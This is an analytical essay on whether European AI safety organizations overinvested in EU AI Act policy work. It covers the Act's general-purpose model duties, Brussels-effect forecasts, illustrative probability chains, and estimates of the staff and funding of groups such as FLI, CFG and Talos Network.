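# Whether European AI safety organizations overinvested in EU policy work

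## The question, the organizations and the EU rules

The AI Act is the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns everyday uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, but one chapter deals with the most capable AI models and the large-scale harm they could cause. Since about 2021, a handful of non-profit groups in Europe have lobbied for that chapter, defended it and, lately, pressed the European Commission to enforce it. They worry mainly about severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, for example if a model helps someone build a biological weapon or its developers lose control of it. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, are American. The groups were betting that EU law would change what those companies do, and not only for their European customers.

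European AI safety organizations overinvested in EU policy if the last people and euros they put into it would have reduced the risk from AI more elsewhere, for instance in technical research or in work on national governments. Consider a hypothetical team of ten people working on the AI Act. The first two know the file, get meetings with the negotiators and win a clause on the most capable models. The next four help fend off attempts to delete it. The last four write position papers that repeat what the other six have already told everyone. The team's average return per person may have been high, but the last four would still have done more good in a research lab. Economists call what those four add the marginal return.

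Let *E*(*x*) be the risk reduction from spending *x* on EU policy, *A*(*y*) the risk reduction from spending *y* on the best alternative, and *B* the total budget. Overinvestment means that *E*′(*x*) < *A*′(*B* − *x*), so one more euro spent on EU policy reduces risk less than it would elsewhere. This condition doesn't depend on the size of *E*(*x*). The groups could have overinvested even if the AI Act did a great deal of good, and a disappointing Act wouldn't prove that they had, since the alternatives might have been worse. The alternatives also have to be ones these particular people could have pursued. A lawyer with five years of experience in EU product regulation, for example, couldn't simply have switched to machine learning research.

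Whether the choice was reasonable given what people knew at the time is also a separate question from whether it looks right in December 2026, given the results so far, and the answers may differ. In the spring of 2021, ChatGPT was a year and a half away and Donald Trump had just left the White House. A funder could have backed policy work in Brussels then for good reasons and still got poor results, or got good results by luck despite poor reasoning.

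### The organizations

Seven groups matter most here, and they differ in how much of their work is policy.

The Future of Life Institute is an international non-profit that also works in the United States and at the UN. Its Brussels office opened in mid-2021, NEWS.am reported, as discussion of the proposed AI Act was starting. In early 2022, Brakel and Uuk, then its entire EU team, told prospective recruits that the institute as a whole makes grants and publishes research. The EU team itself works on policy. The institute's *Policy and Research* page gives its European focus as "strong EU AI Act implementation", along with a treaty on autonomous weapons. The institute also runs a widely used online copy of the Act and a newsletter about it, so much of what outsiders read about the law comes from a group that lobbied on it.

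The Future Society, which works from the United States and Europe, does only policy work. It says it has advised decision-makers since 2014, and its *Press Room* page lists programmes on international AI governance, European AI governance and AI security policy. Pour Demain also does only policy work. RegHorizon's *David Marti*, a profile of Pour Demain's AI programme manager, describes the organization as a Swiss think tank that makes recommendations at national and international level. According to Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*, one of the two leads of Pour Demain's EU work previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of a European Parliament committee.

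The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) combines foresight studies with advocacy. According to CFG's *Our mission*, two entrepreneurs conceived it in 2021, and it set up its headquarters in Brussels in 2023. CFG's *Annual Report 2025* lists advanced AI as one of four core programmes, alongside neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions, so CFG only partly fits this group. Talos Network trains people for careers in European AI policy and helps place them at other organizations.

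The other two groups, both French, do technical work as well as policy. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, combines research with teaching and advocacy. SaferAI works on methods for measuring and managing the risks of AI models, and lobbies for rules requiring companies to use them.

Nearly all seven organizations publish reports, and a report on how to implement Article 55 could be called research. But people who complain that Europe has too much policy work usually mean technical safety research when they talk about research, and only CeSIA and SaferAI do much of that in-house. The other five would have had to hire different people to shift into it.

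European AI safety organizations are still investing in EU policy work. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that SaferAI and other organizations wrote to the Commission in the summer of 2026, asking it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter with much the same message, according to Uuk (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

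### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and puts conditions on "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams or deciding who gets credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Most other uses face few conditions or none. The groups above care mainly about Chapter V, which sets requirements for AI models themselves, regardless of what people later build with them.

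The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A chatbot built around such a model is an "AI system" under the Act. Since "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source releases.

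The heavier duties start at a threshold a hundred times higher. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as of 27 July 2026, keeps this threshold unchanged after the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law from the same month that mainly delayed and simplified other duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can amend the threshold as technology advances.

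Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. Article 51 of the Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to revise the threshold.

The long legal definition of systemic risk amounts to large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists more specific risks: incidents involving nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical hazards, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and threats to fundamental rights. Apart from threats to fundamental rights, this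 list closely matches the risks that AI safety organizations exist to address.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, sets out what providers of these models must do:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document the tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development
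- track serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 does not require a company to get approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, before releasing one. The law's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the European market. How far the duties apply inside a lab before release is therefore less clear than the mention of "development" in the second duty might suggest.

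Words like "adequate" and "state of the art" are vague, and the Code of Practice is meant to make them more specific. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents this as a way to reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

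Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might be an early sign of future norms worldwide.

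### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach political agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains enforcement powers over those providers |
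| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models already on the market before August 2025 |

The Omnibus has a limited effect on this timetable because it does not amend the systemic-risk threshold or the four duties. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56 in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text. The long delays apply to high-risk uses.

For a year, the model providers had duties but the Commission could not punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate them, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways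 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Enforcement began more than five years after the law was proposed and only four months ago, so any verdict from hindsight rests on a very short record of enforcement.

### The Brussels effect and the chain behind the bet

Stan also pointed out that the new powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. That is ordinary jurisdiction over a market, but the groups also hoped the rules would spread beyond the EU. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper. The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies apply EU rules to their business everywhere, typically because one way of working is cheaper than two. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when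 governments outside the EU copy its rules into their own law.

For money spent in Brussels to make a model safer in California, a whole chain of things has to happen:

1. The groups put people and money into EU policy.
2. Those people get provisions into the Act and the Code that would otherwise have been weaker or missing.
3. The provisions survive political pressure, both from inside the EU and from Washington.
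4. The AI Office enforces them against companies that would rather not comply.
5. Frontier developers change how they build and release models, and do so worldwide.

Chains like this are easy to overrate because each link can look fairly solid on its own. If the first link is a given and each of the other four independently has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. These figures are made up, and the real links aren't independent. A US government that can frighten Brussels into softening a law can probably frighten it out of enforcing one too. The chain can also partly succeed, since a rule that changes a company's conduct only in Europe still does some good. On the second link, if Parliament would have regulated the largest models anyway, the groups can claim credit only for the difference they made to the text.

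A 24% chance might still be an excellent bet. That depends on how much risk the rules would remove if all the conditions held, how much the last few people working in Brussels raised that chance, and what those people would have achieved in a research lab or a national capital.

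## The case for Brussels as it was made before the rules existed

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention general-purpose models. People worried about advanced AI were already arguing over whether to work on the Act anyway, and some of that argument can still be read on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. A post from early 2022, *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, collects the arguments on both sides of working in the EU on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Its author believed that the EU mattered, but tried to make the opposing case as strong as possible and left readers to weigh the two.

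### Reasons to go

The post starts with the Brussels effect, which would make influence in Brussels worth more than the size of the EU alone would suggest.

Timing also mattered, because negotiators were still working on the Act and had to settle what words like "accuracy" and "robustness" would mean in law. A draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, had just added general-purpose AI. EU laws take years to write and longer to replace, so according to the post, these definitions were likely to shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years. Anyone who waited for better evidence would miss the negotiations.

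Hardly anyone was doing the work, either. The post estimated that effective altruists working on EU AI governance amounted to about five full-time equivalents, not counting people outside the movement, such as digital rights groups and company lobbyists. One more full-time person would have increased that workforce by about a fifth. In the comments, the post's author called the lack of investment an "unfortunate mistake".

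But the same number was also used to argue against Brussels. With five people there were few stable jobs and few colleagues to learn from, whereas Washington and Oxford had well-funded research centers where newcomers could specialize. Donors also had almost nobody on the ground who could tell them how to spend money well. Both arguments can be right, because a sixth person adds a lot as long as there is an organization for them to work in.

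EU citizens also had a more personal reason to work in Brussels, since they can apply for posts in the EU institutions but not for many US government jobs. *How Europe might matter for AI governance*, a forum post from before Brexit, considered this kind of personal fit the best reason to work on European governance and found the more general reasons "fairly weak". Personal fit is a good reason for a Portuguese lawyer for whom a White House job was never a realistic alternative, but a weaker one for a donor, who can send money to Washington as easily as to Brussels.

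Another argument for EU work was that it would build political capital, meaning the contacts, credibility and expertise that let someone influence later decisions, which take years to acquire. According to the 2022 post, the officials in charge when AGI arrives would probably be people who had worked on earlier AI laws, much as the influential people in AI policy at the time had often come from privacy or cybersecurity. One commenter added that officials who know about AI get a reputation as technology experts in general, which helps them on other topics. The post's author agreed but noted that contacts and local knowledge don't transfer elsewhere, so people would have spent years building relationships with the wrong officials if the EU turned out not to matter.

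Two further arguments compared EU law with its alternatives. Safety-minded people had hoped to influence AI companies from the inside, but DeepMind had failed to win more independence from its owner, Google, and key safety staff had left OpenAI. That made outside rules look more necessary. The EU also looked more willing than the US or China to write them, because its treaties contain the precautionary principle (roughly, acting against a serious risk before the proof is complete) and because a bloc that is behind in AI has an incentive to slow the leaders down. But being behind can easily also give a bloc an incentive to spare its own companies so that they can catch up.

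### Reasons to stay away

The most obvious objection was that the EU had no leading AI companies. Of 74 AGI projects in a survey cited in the 2022 post, 10 were in the EU, and they were far from the best funded. *How Europe might matter for AI governance* had singled out DeepMind, in London, as the possible European lever most worth investigating, and noted that Brexit would leave that lever to the UK alone. The objection is weaker if the Brussels effect works, since that effect depends on where a company's customers are, but it is serious for every other kind of influence.

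Timing was a harder problem. The 2022 post conceded that legislation would matter little if AGI arrived within about five years, before the law had changed how companies work, or after more than 40, when the law's influence would have faded. The Commission gained its power to fine model providers in August 2026, about four and a half years after the post. If AGI arrived five years after the post, there would be a few months of enforcement before it.

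In the comments, another reader doubted that the EU could ever act as quickly and decisively as a US president can by executive order. The post's author accepted much of this, noting that 27 governments keep a large say in EU decisions and that the EU's own budget is about 1.5% of GDP, against about 20% for the US. The author also accepted that the US would have the advantage if AGI called for a one-off intervention within three to six months. But the author hoped that by then an EU agency would already have been inspecting AI companies' code for more than 20 years, which assumed that AGI was at least that far away.

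A third objection was that AGI might be developed in a military program. The EU has no counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it has very little influence over what foreign armed forces build. The AI Act doesn't cover military uses.

The last group of objections concerned the possible downsides of policy work. EU rules could slow American companies more than Chinese ones, since the American companies earn more in Europe. Public debate could turn safety into a partisan topic, as happened with climate science. The movement might also be wasting scarce staff. The post acknowledges that nobody could show that a given recommendation would make the Act better than it would otherwise have been. It adds that the same staff and money might reduce risk more in technical research, and that work in the US and China might achieve more. These objections essentially raised the overinvestment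 question four years before there were results to examine.

### Why a company would obey EU rules outside the EU

Most of the case for Brussels rested on a theory about companies. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its standards without international institutions or the cooperation of other countries. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview, gives five conditions for this, all of which have to hold together:

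1. The EU has a consumer market so large that global companies can't afford to leave it.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to write and apply rules.
3. It has the political will to make those rules strict.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
5. Companies find it hard, or not worth their while, to split production into a European version and a version for everyone else.

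The fifth matters most to the theory because it explains why companies follow some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. The obstacle to splitting can be legal, as with a global merger, which two companies can't complete in one country and abandon in another. It can be technical, when engineers can't separate the data or services of different regions. Or it can be economic, when making two versions costs more than the company saves by having a laxer one. Bradford adds that reputation can also matter, since some companies don't want to tell American customers that Europeans get better protection.

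Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the draft AI Act and made it more exact. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it has to build a version that complies with EU law, then decide whether to sell that version elsewhere or maintain a second one.

The second decision comes down to a comparison of profits outside the EU. Let *R*₁ be the company's revenue there from the compliant version, *R*₂ its revenue there from a version that ignores EU rules, *C* the running cost of compliance outside the EU (extra staff to monitor the system, for example), and *D* the cost of maintaining two versions. If we leave out the cost of obeying other countries' laws, the company sells one version worldwide when

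*R*₁ − *C* > *R*₂ − *D*, or equivalently *D* > (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + *C*.

To stay in Europe, the company has already paid the fixed cost of complying, so that cost doesn't affect whether it runs one version or two. That choice depends on whether running two versions costs more than the lost sales and extra compliance work combined.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling the compliant version worldwide would cost a developer €30 million in lost sales and €20 million in additional monitoring. If the EU rule affects how the developer trains its model, a second version would require another training run at, say, €200 million, so the developer will sell the compliant version everywhere. If a filter on the model's answers is enough to comply, a second version might cost €1 million, so the developer will use the filter only in the EU.

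Siegmann and Anderljung call the first case early forking, because the two versions separate near the start of production. Tesla is one of their examples of the opposite. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and did not change its cars elsewhere.

Their framework gives mixed results for the safety duties that the Act eventually contained. Cybersecurity is hard to limit to one region, since a thief can steal a model from whichever data center is least secure. A test for dangerous capabilities costs the same whether the company acts on the result in one region or in all of them. Safeguards on what a model will answer are much easier to limit to Europe. The company can also release a model later in the EU, or not at all, so the first decision is never fully settled. Only what frontier developers have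 done since then can show which of these options they chose.

### What the forecasts said

Siegmann and Anderljung "tentatively" concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. They were most confident about products the EU already regulated for safety, especially medical devices, because manufacturers tend to make one device for the whole world and would have to repeat expensive studies if they changed it. They also thought an effect was plausible for software used to hire and manage workers. They expected little effect from the bans, or for government uses of AI, where markets are mostly regional.

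For general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, their verdict was "likely for some", with conditions. The final Act might not cover such models at all. If it did, the market for high-risk uses, such as hiring, would have to grow large enough for developers to care about it, and compliance would have to require early changes, for example in a model's initial training. Developers could also avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses, as OpenAI already did for some uses of GPT-3.

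The forecast was therefore firmest on the issues that mattered least to AI safety organizations. Better documentation for medical devices is useful, but it has little to do with losing control of an advanced model. The drafts that Siegmann and Anderljung examined did not include the duties on models with systemic risk. Anyone who cited their paper in 2022 as a reason to work on frontier AI was relying on a conditional "likely for some" and extrapolating to rules that did not exist yet.

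The paper does have evidence from earlier laws. After the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, 58% of popular websites offered American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. This is a real de facto effect, but adding a deletion tool for everyone costs a website little, so it doesn't follow that a developer would accept an expensive restriction on its best model.

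Siegmann and Anderljung thought it much less likely that US federal law would copy the Act, though California might copy some of it, as it had with EU data protection law. Since nearly all frontier developers are American, most of the hope for safer models depended on companies choosing to follow the Act worldwide.

The main sceptic at the time was Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. His June 2022 Brookings paper, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, predicted that the effect would be limited. Engler expected it to be strong for platforms like LinkedIn, whose algorithms draw on one worldwide network of users. But he observed that code is far more flexible than a conveyor belt. A company that builds a separate hiring model for every client and country already runs many versions, so it has no reason to pay for human oversight of the ones that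 EU law doesn't reach.

Engler and Anderljung debated the question that November at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, which published the transcript as *The Brussels effect* (2022). Anderljung suspected they agreed on most of the details and differed in how they summed them up, which seems about right. But they did disagree about general-purpose models. Anderljung thought the Council's latest proposal might be a step in the right direction, while Engler called it "deeply confused", partly because it had no real definition of what it regulated. Both warned the EU against rushing the law to be first.

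The scepticism continued after the negotiations ended. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an academic article from soon after the Act was adopted, argued that it was too early to test the theory against evidence and that the theory may overestimate the Act's global impact.

### How AI develops changes the answer

All these forecasts assumed that AI companies would keep selling products to customers and obeying the laws of the places where they sell. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, a forum post online by early 2022, considers what happens if they don't. It compares a slow take-off, in which private companies improve AI step by step, with a fast take-off, in which governments and a few companies race for a sudden breakthrough that gives the winner nearly everything.

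| Condition | Slow take-off | Fast take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Political will to regulate | Holds | Holds |
| Market size | Holds: few companies would give up Europe | Fails: winning the race is worth more than European sales |
| Regulatory capacity | Holds: running the single market is a core EU skill | Fails: member states block rules that conflict with their national interests |
| Targets that can't move | Holds | Fails: developers move away, or lose to rivals that do |
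| Products that are costly to split | Holds | Holds |

Because Bradford's theory requires all five conditions, it does not hold when three of them fail. This is a problem for anyone choosing where to work, because the people who worry most about AI safety often do so because they expect rapid progress and a race, the circumstances in which EU law has the least influence.

The two scenarios combine features that don't have to occur together, as the post's author admitted in the comments. Progress can be very fast while private companies remain in charge. A company in a race still has to pay for its computing power, partly with revenue from European customers, so market size may keep mattering longer than the table suggests. Still, an estimate of what EU policy work is worth depends on a forecast of AI progress, even if that forecast is unstated.

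### Multiplying the links

Siegmann and Anderljung used words rather than percentages for their main conclusions, and the 2022 post left its arguments unweighed. Putting numbers on the chain shows how much depends on each part. The following are invented:

- The groups shape the text in a useful way: 0.5
- The useful part survives political pressure: 0.7
- The AI Office enforces it: 0.4
- Companies apply it everywhere: 0.5

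The chance that everything works is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.07, or 7%. Doubling the chance of enforcement to 0.8 would double the total to 14%. Adding just 0.1 to the chance of enforcement would raise the total to 8.75%, while adding 0.1 to the chance of survival would raise it only to 8%, because enforcement is the least likely step and the same addition is a larger proportional increase. But the groups may have little influence over enforcement, since they can help write a law but the Commission decides whether to use it.

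The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much one more person adds. The last three numbers multiply to 0.14, so if a sixth person raises the first number from 0.50 to 0.55, the chance of full success rises by 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007. If a fiftieth person raises the first number by only 0.005, the gain is a tenth as large.

Because the links aren't independent, each number should be the chance that a link holds *given that the earlier ones have held*. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. In a friendly climate, the rules survive with probability 0.95 and the AI Office then enforces them with probability 0.7. In a hostile climate, those probabilities are 0.45 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.4, but the chance that both links hold is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.355, compared with 0.28 from multiplying the averages. This makes the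 probability of the whole chain about 9%.

Correlation makes the bet slightly better on average. It also makes success depend far more on the climate, with a chance of about 17% in the friendly climate and 1% in the hostile one. A funder who learns which climate it is should change plans substantially.

Success early in the chain can also lower the odds of success later. If the groups win stricter text, companies and governments will fight it harder, and a developer will save more by keeping a laxer version for the rest of the world.

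The 7% also leaves out partial success, although Siegmann and Anderljung explicitly allowed for degrees of diffusion. If compliance in Europe alone is worth a fifth of compliance worldwide, and a rule that survives without enforcement is worth a tenth because some companies will follow it anyway, these outcomes add 0.014 and 0.021, raising the expected value from 0.07 to 0.105. The chain also omits political capital, since an official who learned the subject while working on a failed law still knows it. Harm belongs in the sum too. If EU rules gave a lead to less careful developers, as one objection held, some outcomes would have negative value.

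### What people could have known

Most of the case against Brussels was available in 2022, well before critics such as Anton Leicht took it up. The forum post alone covers Europe's lack of AI companies, the slowness of legislation, military AI and the possible waste of scarce staff. Engler had explained why companies might comply only in Europe, and Siegmann and Anderljung had described the economic conditions under which they would. Siegmann and Anderljung also said that without enforcement, companies could ignore the rules even inside the EU.

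They didn't think this likely. In their paper, they rated the EU's regulatory capacity as strong, including its ability and interest in punishing violations, and the post on AI trajectories took much the same view for a slow take-off. There was no record of the EU regulating advanced AI models to support either assessment, because the AI Office didn't exist yet. In hindsight, the EU's strong regulatory capacity seems to be the assumption that most needed a separate argument.

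Political pressure on the finished law also got little attention. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the US had avoided some EU privacy requirements through a special agreement. Engler expected foreign governments to influence the technical standards that would fill in the Act's details. Both were thinking of a US that negotiates over EU rules or works around them, which differs from pressing the EU to weaken a law already in force.

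Even so, going to Brussels in 2022 was not foolish. A major law was under negotiation and about five people were working on it, so even a chain with a 7% chance of holding could justify several more, particularly EU citizens with few openings in Washington. But this argument depends on the shortage of people, so it weakens as more join. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, another forum post, lists ways in which the EU could matter but still says the EU was "probably getting enough attention from AI governance people."

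## How many people and how much money went into EU policy

There is no official total for what AI safety organizations spend on EU policy. Their annual reports give a budget for the whole organization, and most of these organizations also work on other topics or in other places. Lobbyists declare their staff in the EU's Transparency Register, but since September 2021 non-commercial organizations haven't had to declare a lobbying budget there. LobbyFacts, which republishes the register's data, warns that registrants supply nearly all of it and that it may not have been checked. Anyone counting the people and money therefore has to start from each group's overall size and estimate how much of it went to EU policy.

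### Group by group

CFG had 35 full-time equivalents in 2025 and spent €7.28 million, of which €5.58 million came from income and the rest from reserves. An even split among its four programmes would give advanced AI about nine people and €1.8 million, including overheads. The AI team didn't work only on the AI Act. It put much of its effort in 2025 into a "CERN for AI", a proposed European research institution. This is EU policy work, but it aims to get the EU to build something and would do little to regulate American companies. The team also built a tracker of how the EU enforces its digital laws, including the AI Act.

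The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a legal research organization with its main offices in Washington and Cambridge, England, so it is only partly European. It belongs in the count because its EU team works mainly on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its staff grew from 20 to 28 that year and it spent $5.1 million. EU law is one of its three research teams, and a third of the total would be about nine people and $1.7 million. LawAI's headcount doesn't capture all of its influence, since two of its former research scholars joined the AI Office in 2025 and three more alumni were due to follow in 2026.

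The Future Society is the only one of these groups with a precise figure for EU work. In 2023, the year negotiators agreed on the Act, it declared four people who spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on EU AI governance. Together they made two full-time equivalents, in an organization with a budget of €1.99 million. Two people's worth of work was enough to get five meetings about the Act with the private offices of EU commissioners between October 2023 and June 2024. (The official count is seven, but the other two entries concern strategic foresight and look like one conversation entered twice.)

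The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is by far the richest of the groups and the hardest to assess. Brakel and Uuk were hiring a third person for their EU team in January 2022. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists total spending of $17.4 million, including $5.3 million on policy research and advocacy. That $5.3 million also paid for work on a California AI bill, a campaign against deepfakes, and conferences on autonomous weapons in Freetown and Vienna. Of the 22 staff named below the executive director, only Uuk has "EU" in his job title, though others, such as the adviser on technical standards, may well have worked on EU files.

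FLI's spending then rose to $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances* page. More than half, $26.7 million, went out as grants. The page breaks spending down by type of expense but not by region, so it doesn't show how much went to lobbying in Brussels. CFG spends a little over €200,000 a year per staff member, and LawAI a little over $200,000, including offices, events and management. At that rate, an EU team of three would cost FLI less than 2% of its 2025 spending.

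| Group | Year | Whole organization | Part aimed at EU AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 2025 | 35 full-time equivalents, €7.28 million | One of four programmes |
| LawAI | 2025 | 20 to 28 staff, $5.1 million | One of three research teams |
| The Future Society | 2023 | €1.99 million | 2 full-time equivalents |
| FLI | 2025 | $46.2 million | Two people in early 2022, hiring a third |
| Talos Network | 2026 | €2.5 million (projected) | Training, mostly for European policy careers |

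Assuming the even splits above and a team of three at FLI, the first four groups come to about 23 people. Counting every employee of CFG and LawAI, including those who work on brain implants or US law, raises the figure to 68. Both figures combine data from different years between 2022 and 2025 and leave out Pour Demain, SaferAI, CeSIA and Talos Network's own staff. The evidence is too limited for an estimate much more precise than "a few dozen". At €200,000 a person, and with Talos Network's budget added, the cost would be roughly €7 million to €16 million a year.

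Adding up budgets also counts some money twice. FLI gave The Future Society €365,000 in 2023, so the money appears in both organizations' accounts. Talos Network, which gets money from FLI, pays for fellows to work at think tanks, including FLI and The Future Society.

Lobby registers can also understate lobbying. FLI's entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists zero euros and zero full-time equivalents for lobbying in Germany in 2025. But it describes occasional events and meetings with members of parliament and names three people who do the lobbying. The true figures are presumably small rather than zero, which suggests that little of this effort went to Berlin, the capital of the EU's largest member state.

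### The training route

Talos Network began as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, run by Training for Good. Each year it takes about 50 people through an eight-week reading group and a week of meetings in Brussels, then places the best of them in think tanks, governments and international organizations for six months. Talos Network says a six-month placement costs €20,000 and a twelve-month placement for someone more senior costs €50,000. Its total projected budget for 2026 is also €50,000 per fellow, assuming 50 fellows, so running the programme costs more per person than a junior placement alone.

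Talos Network counts 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, in jobs that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. Some work at the AI Office, but others work at the UK's AI Security Institute, the OECD or national parliaments, and some work at think tanks whose staff are already counted above. Adding all 58 to the staff numbers above would therefore overstate how many people work on EU law.

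The larger problem is that a placement rate doesn't show where fellows would have worked without the fellowship. People who apply for a fellowship in AI policy already want to work in the field, and many would have found a way in. Fellows hired by think tanks also fill jobs that would otherwise have gone to other candidates. A reader of Talos Network's fundraising post asked whether Talos fellows reduce the risk from AI more than the people employers would have hired instead, and noted that the post's list of uncertainties omitted this question.

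Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 58 would have found similar jobs without the fellowship, and that the employers of the other 29 would otherwise have hired people 80% as good. The fellowship would then have added 29 × 0.2, or about six people's worth of work, minus whatever the 29 would have achieved in other careers. Both percentages are invented, and the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower.

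Junior applicants, at least, seem to be plentiful. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its seasonal research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before. Even if most applicants were unsuitable or wanted to work on US law, an employer turned down by one of them probably had a decent second choice. Talos Network itself suspects that the shortage is of experienced people, who can lead teams and bring their own contacts, and it planned a 2026 programme for people with at least ten years of work experience.

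One argument for the fellowship is that a placement Talos Network pays for might not exist without the money. A think tank with no budget for another researcher would not have hired someone else instead. Employers also seem to value the fellows. In a 2025 survey by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Talos Network came second in the world as a source of AI policy staff. That is evidence that the fellows are good, but it doesn't show whether Brussels was the best place for them.

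The programme also planned to grow much larger. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, an earlier appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Conrad set a goal of more than 400 graduates by 2030, with over 200 of them moving into AI policy careers. The appeal raised nothing. At that point Talos Network had 66 graduates and an annual budget of about $2.9 million.

### Who paid

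Most of Talos Network's money has come from one American source, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which recommends grants that the foundation Good Ventures pays. Open Philanthropy recommended $461,069 for two cohorts of the original fellowship and for Training for Good's running costs, and later $662,378 for Talos Network. Good Ventures lists two more grants totaling $1,493,840. These grants total about $2.6 million. The Future of Life Institute added $129,000, according to its grant page *Talos Network* (2026).

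Coefficient Giving has put larger sums into similar work elsewhere. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) lists a single grant of $2.8 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization with offices in London and Washington, which is more than all the documented Talos Network grants combined. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship in 2025, compared with about 50 a year at Talos Network. Another Open Philanthropy grant gave ERA, which runs research fellowships on AI risk, about $2.3 million for two programmes and a conference.

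The Future Society named five major donors that supplied nearly all of its 2023 budget. The largest were DALHAP Investments (€750,000), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (€377,000) and FLI (€365,000). CFG started with money from two foundations and is now looking for a wider range of donors.

FLI's money comes mainly from a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2024 it raised about $85,000 and drew the rest of its $17.4 million in funding from its endowment. Its German register entry lists an unrestricted gift of about €38.5 million from the Lightcone Foundation in 2025, which seems inconsistent with FLI's description of its fundraising that year as limited.

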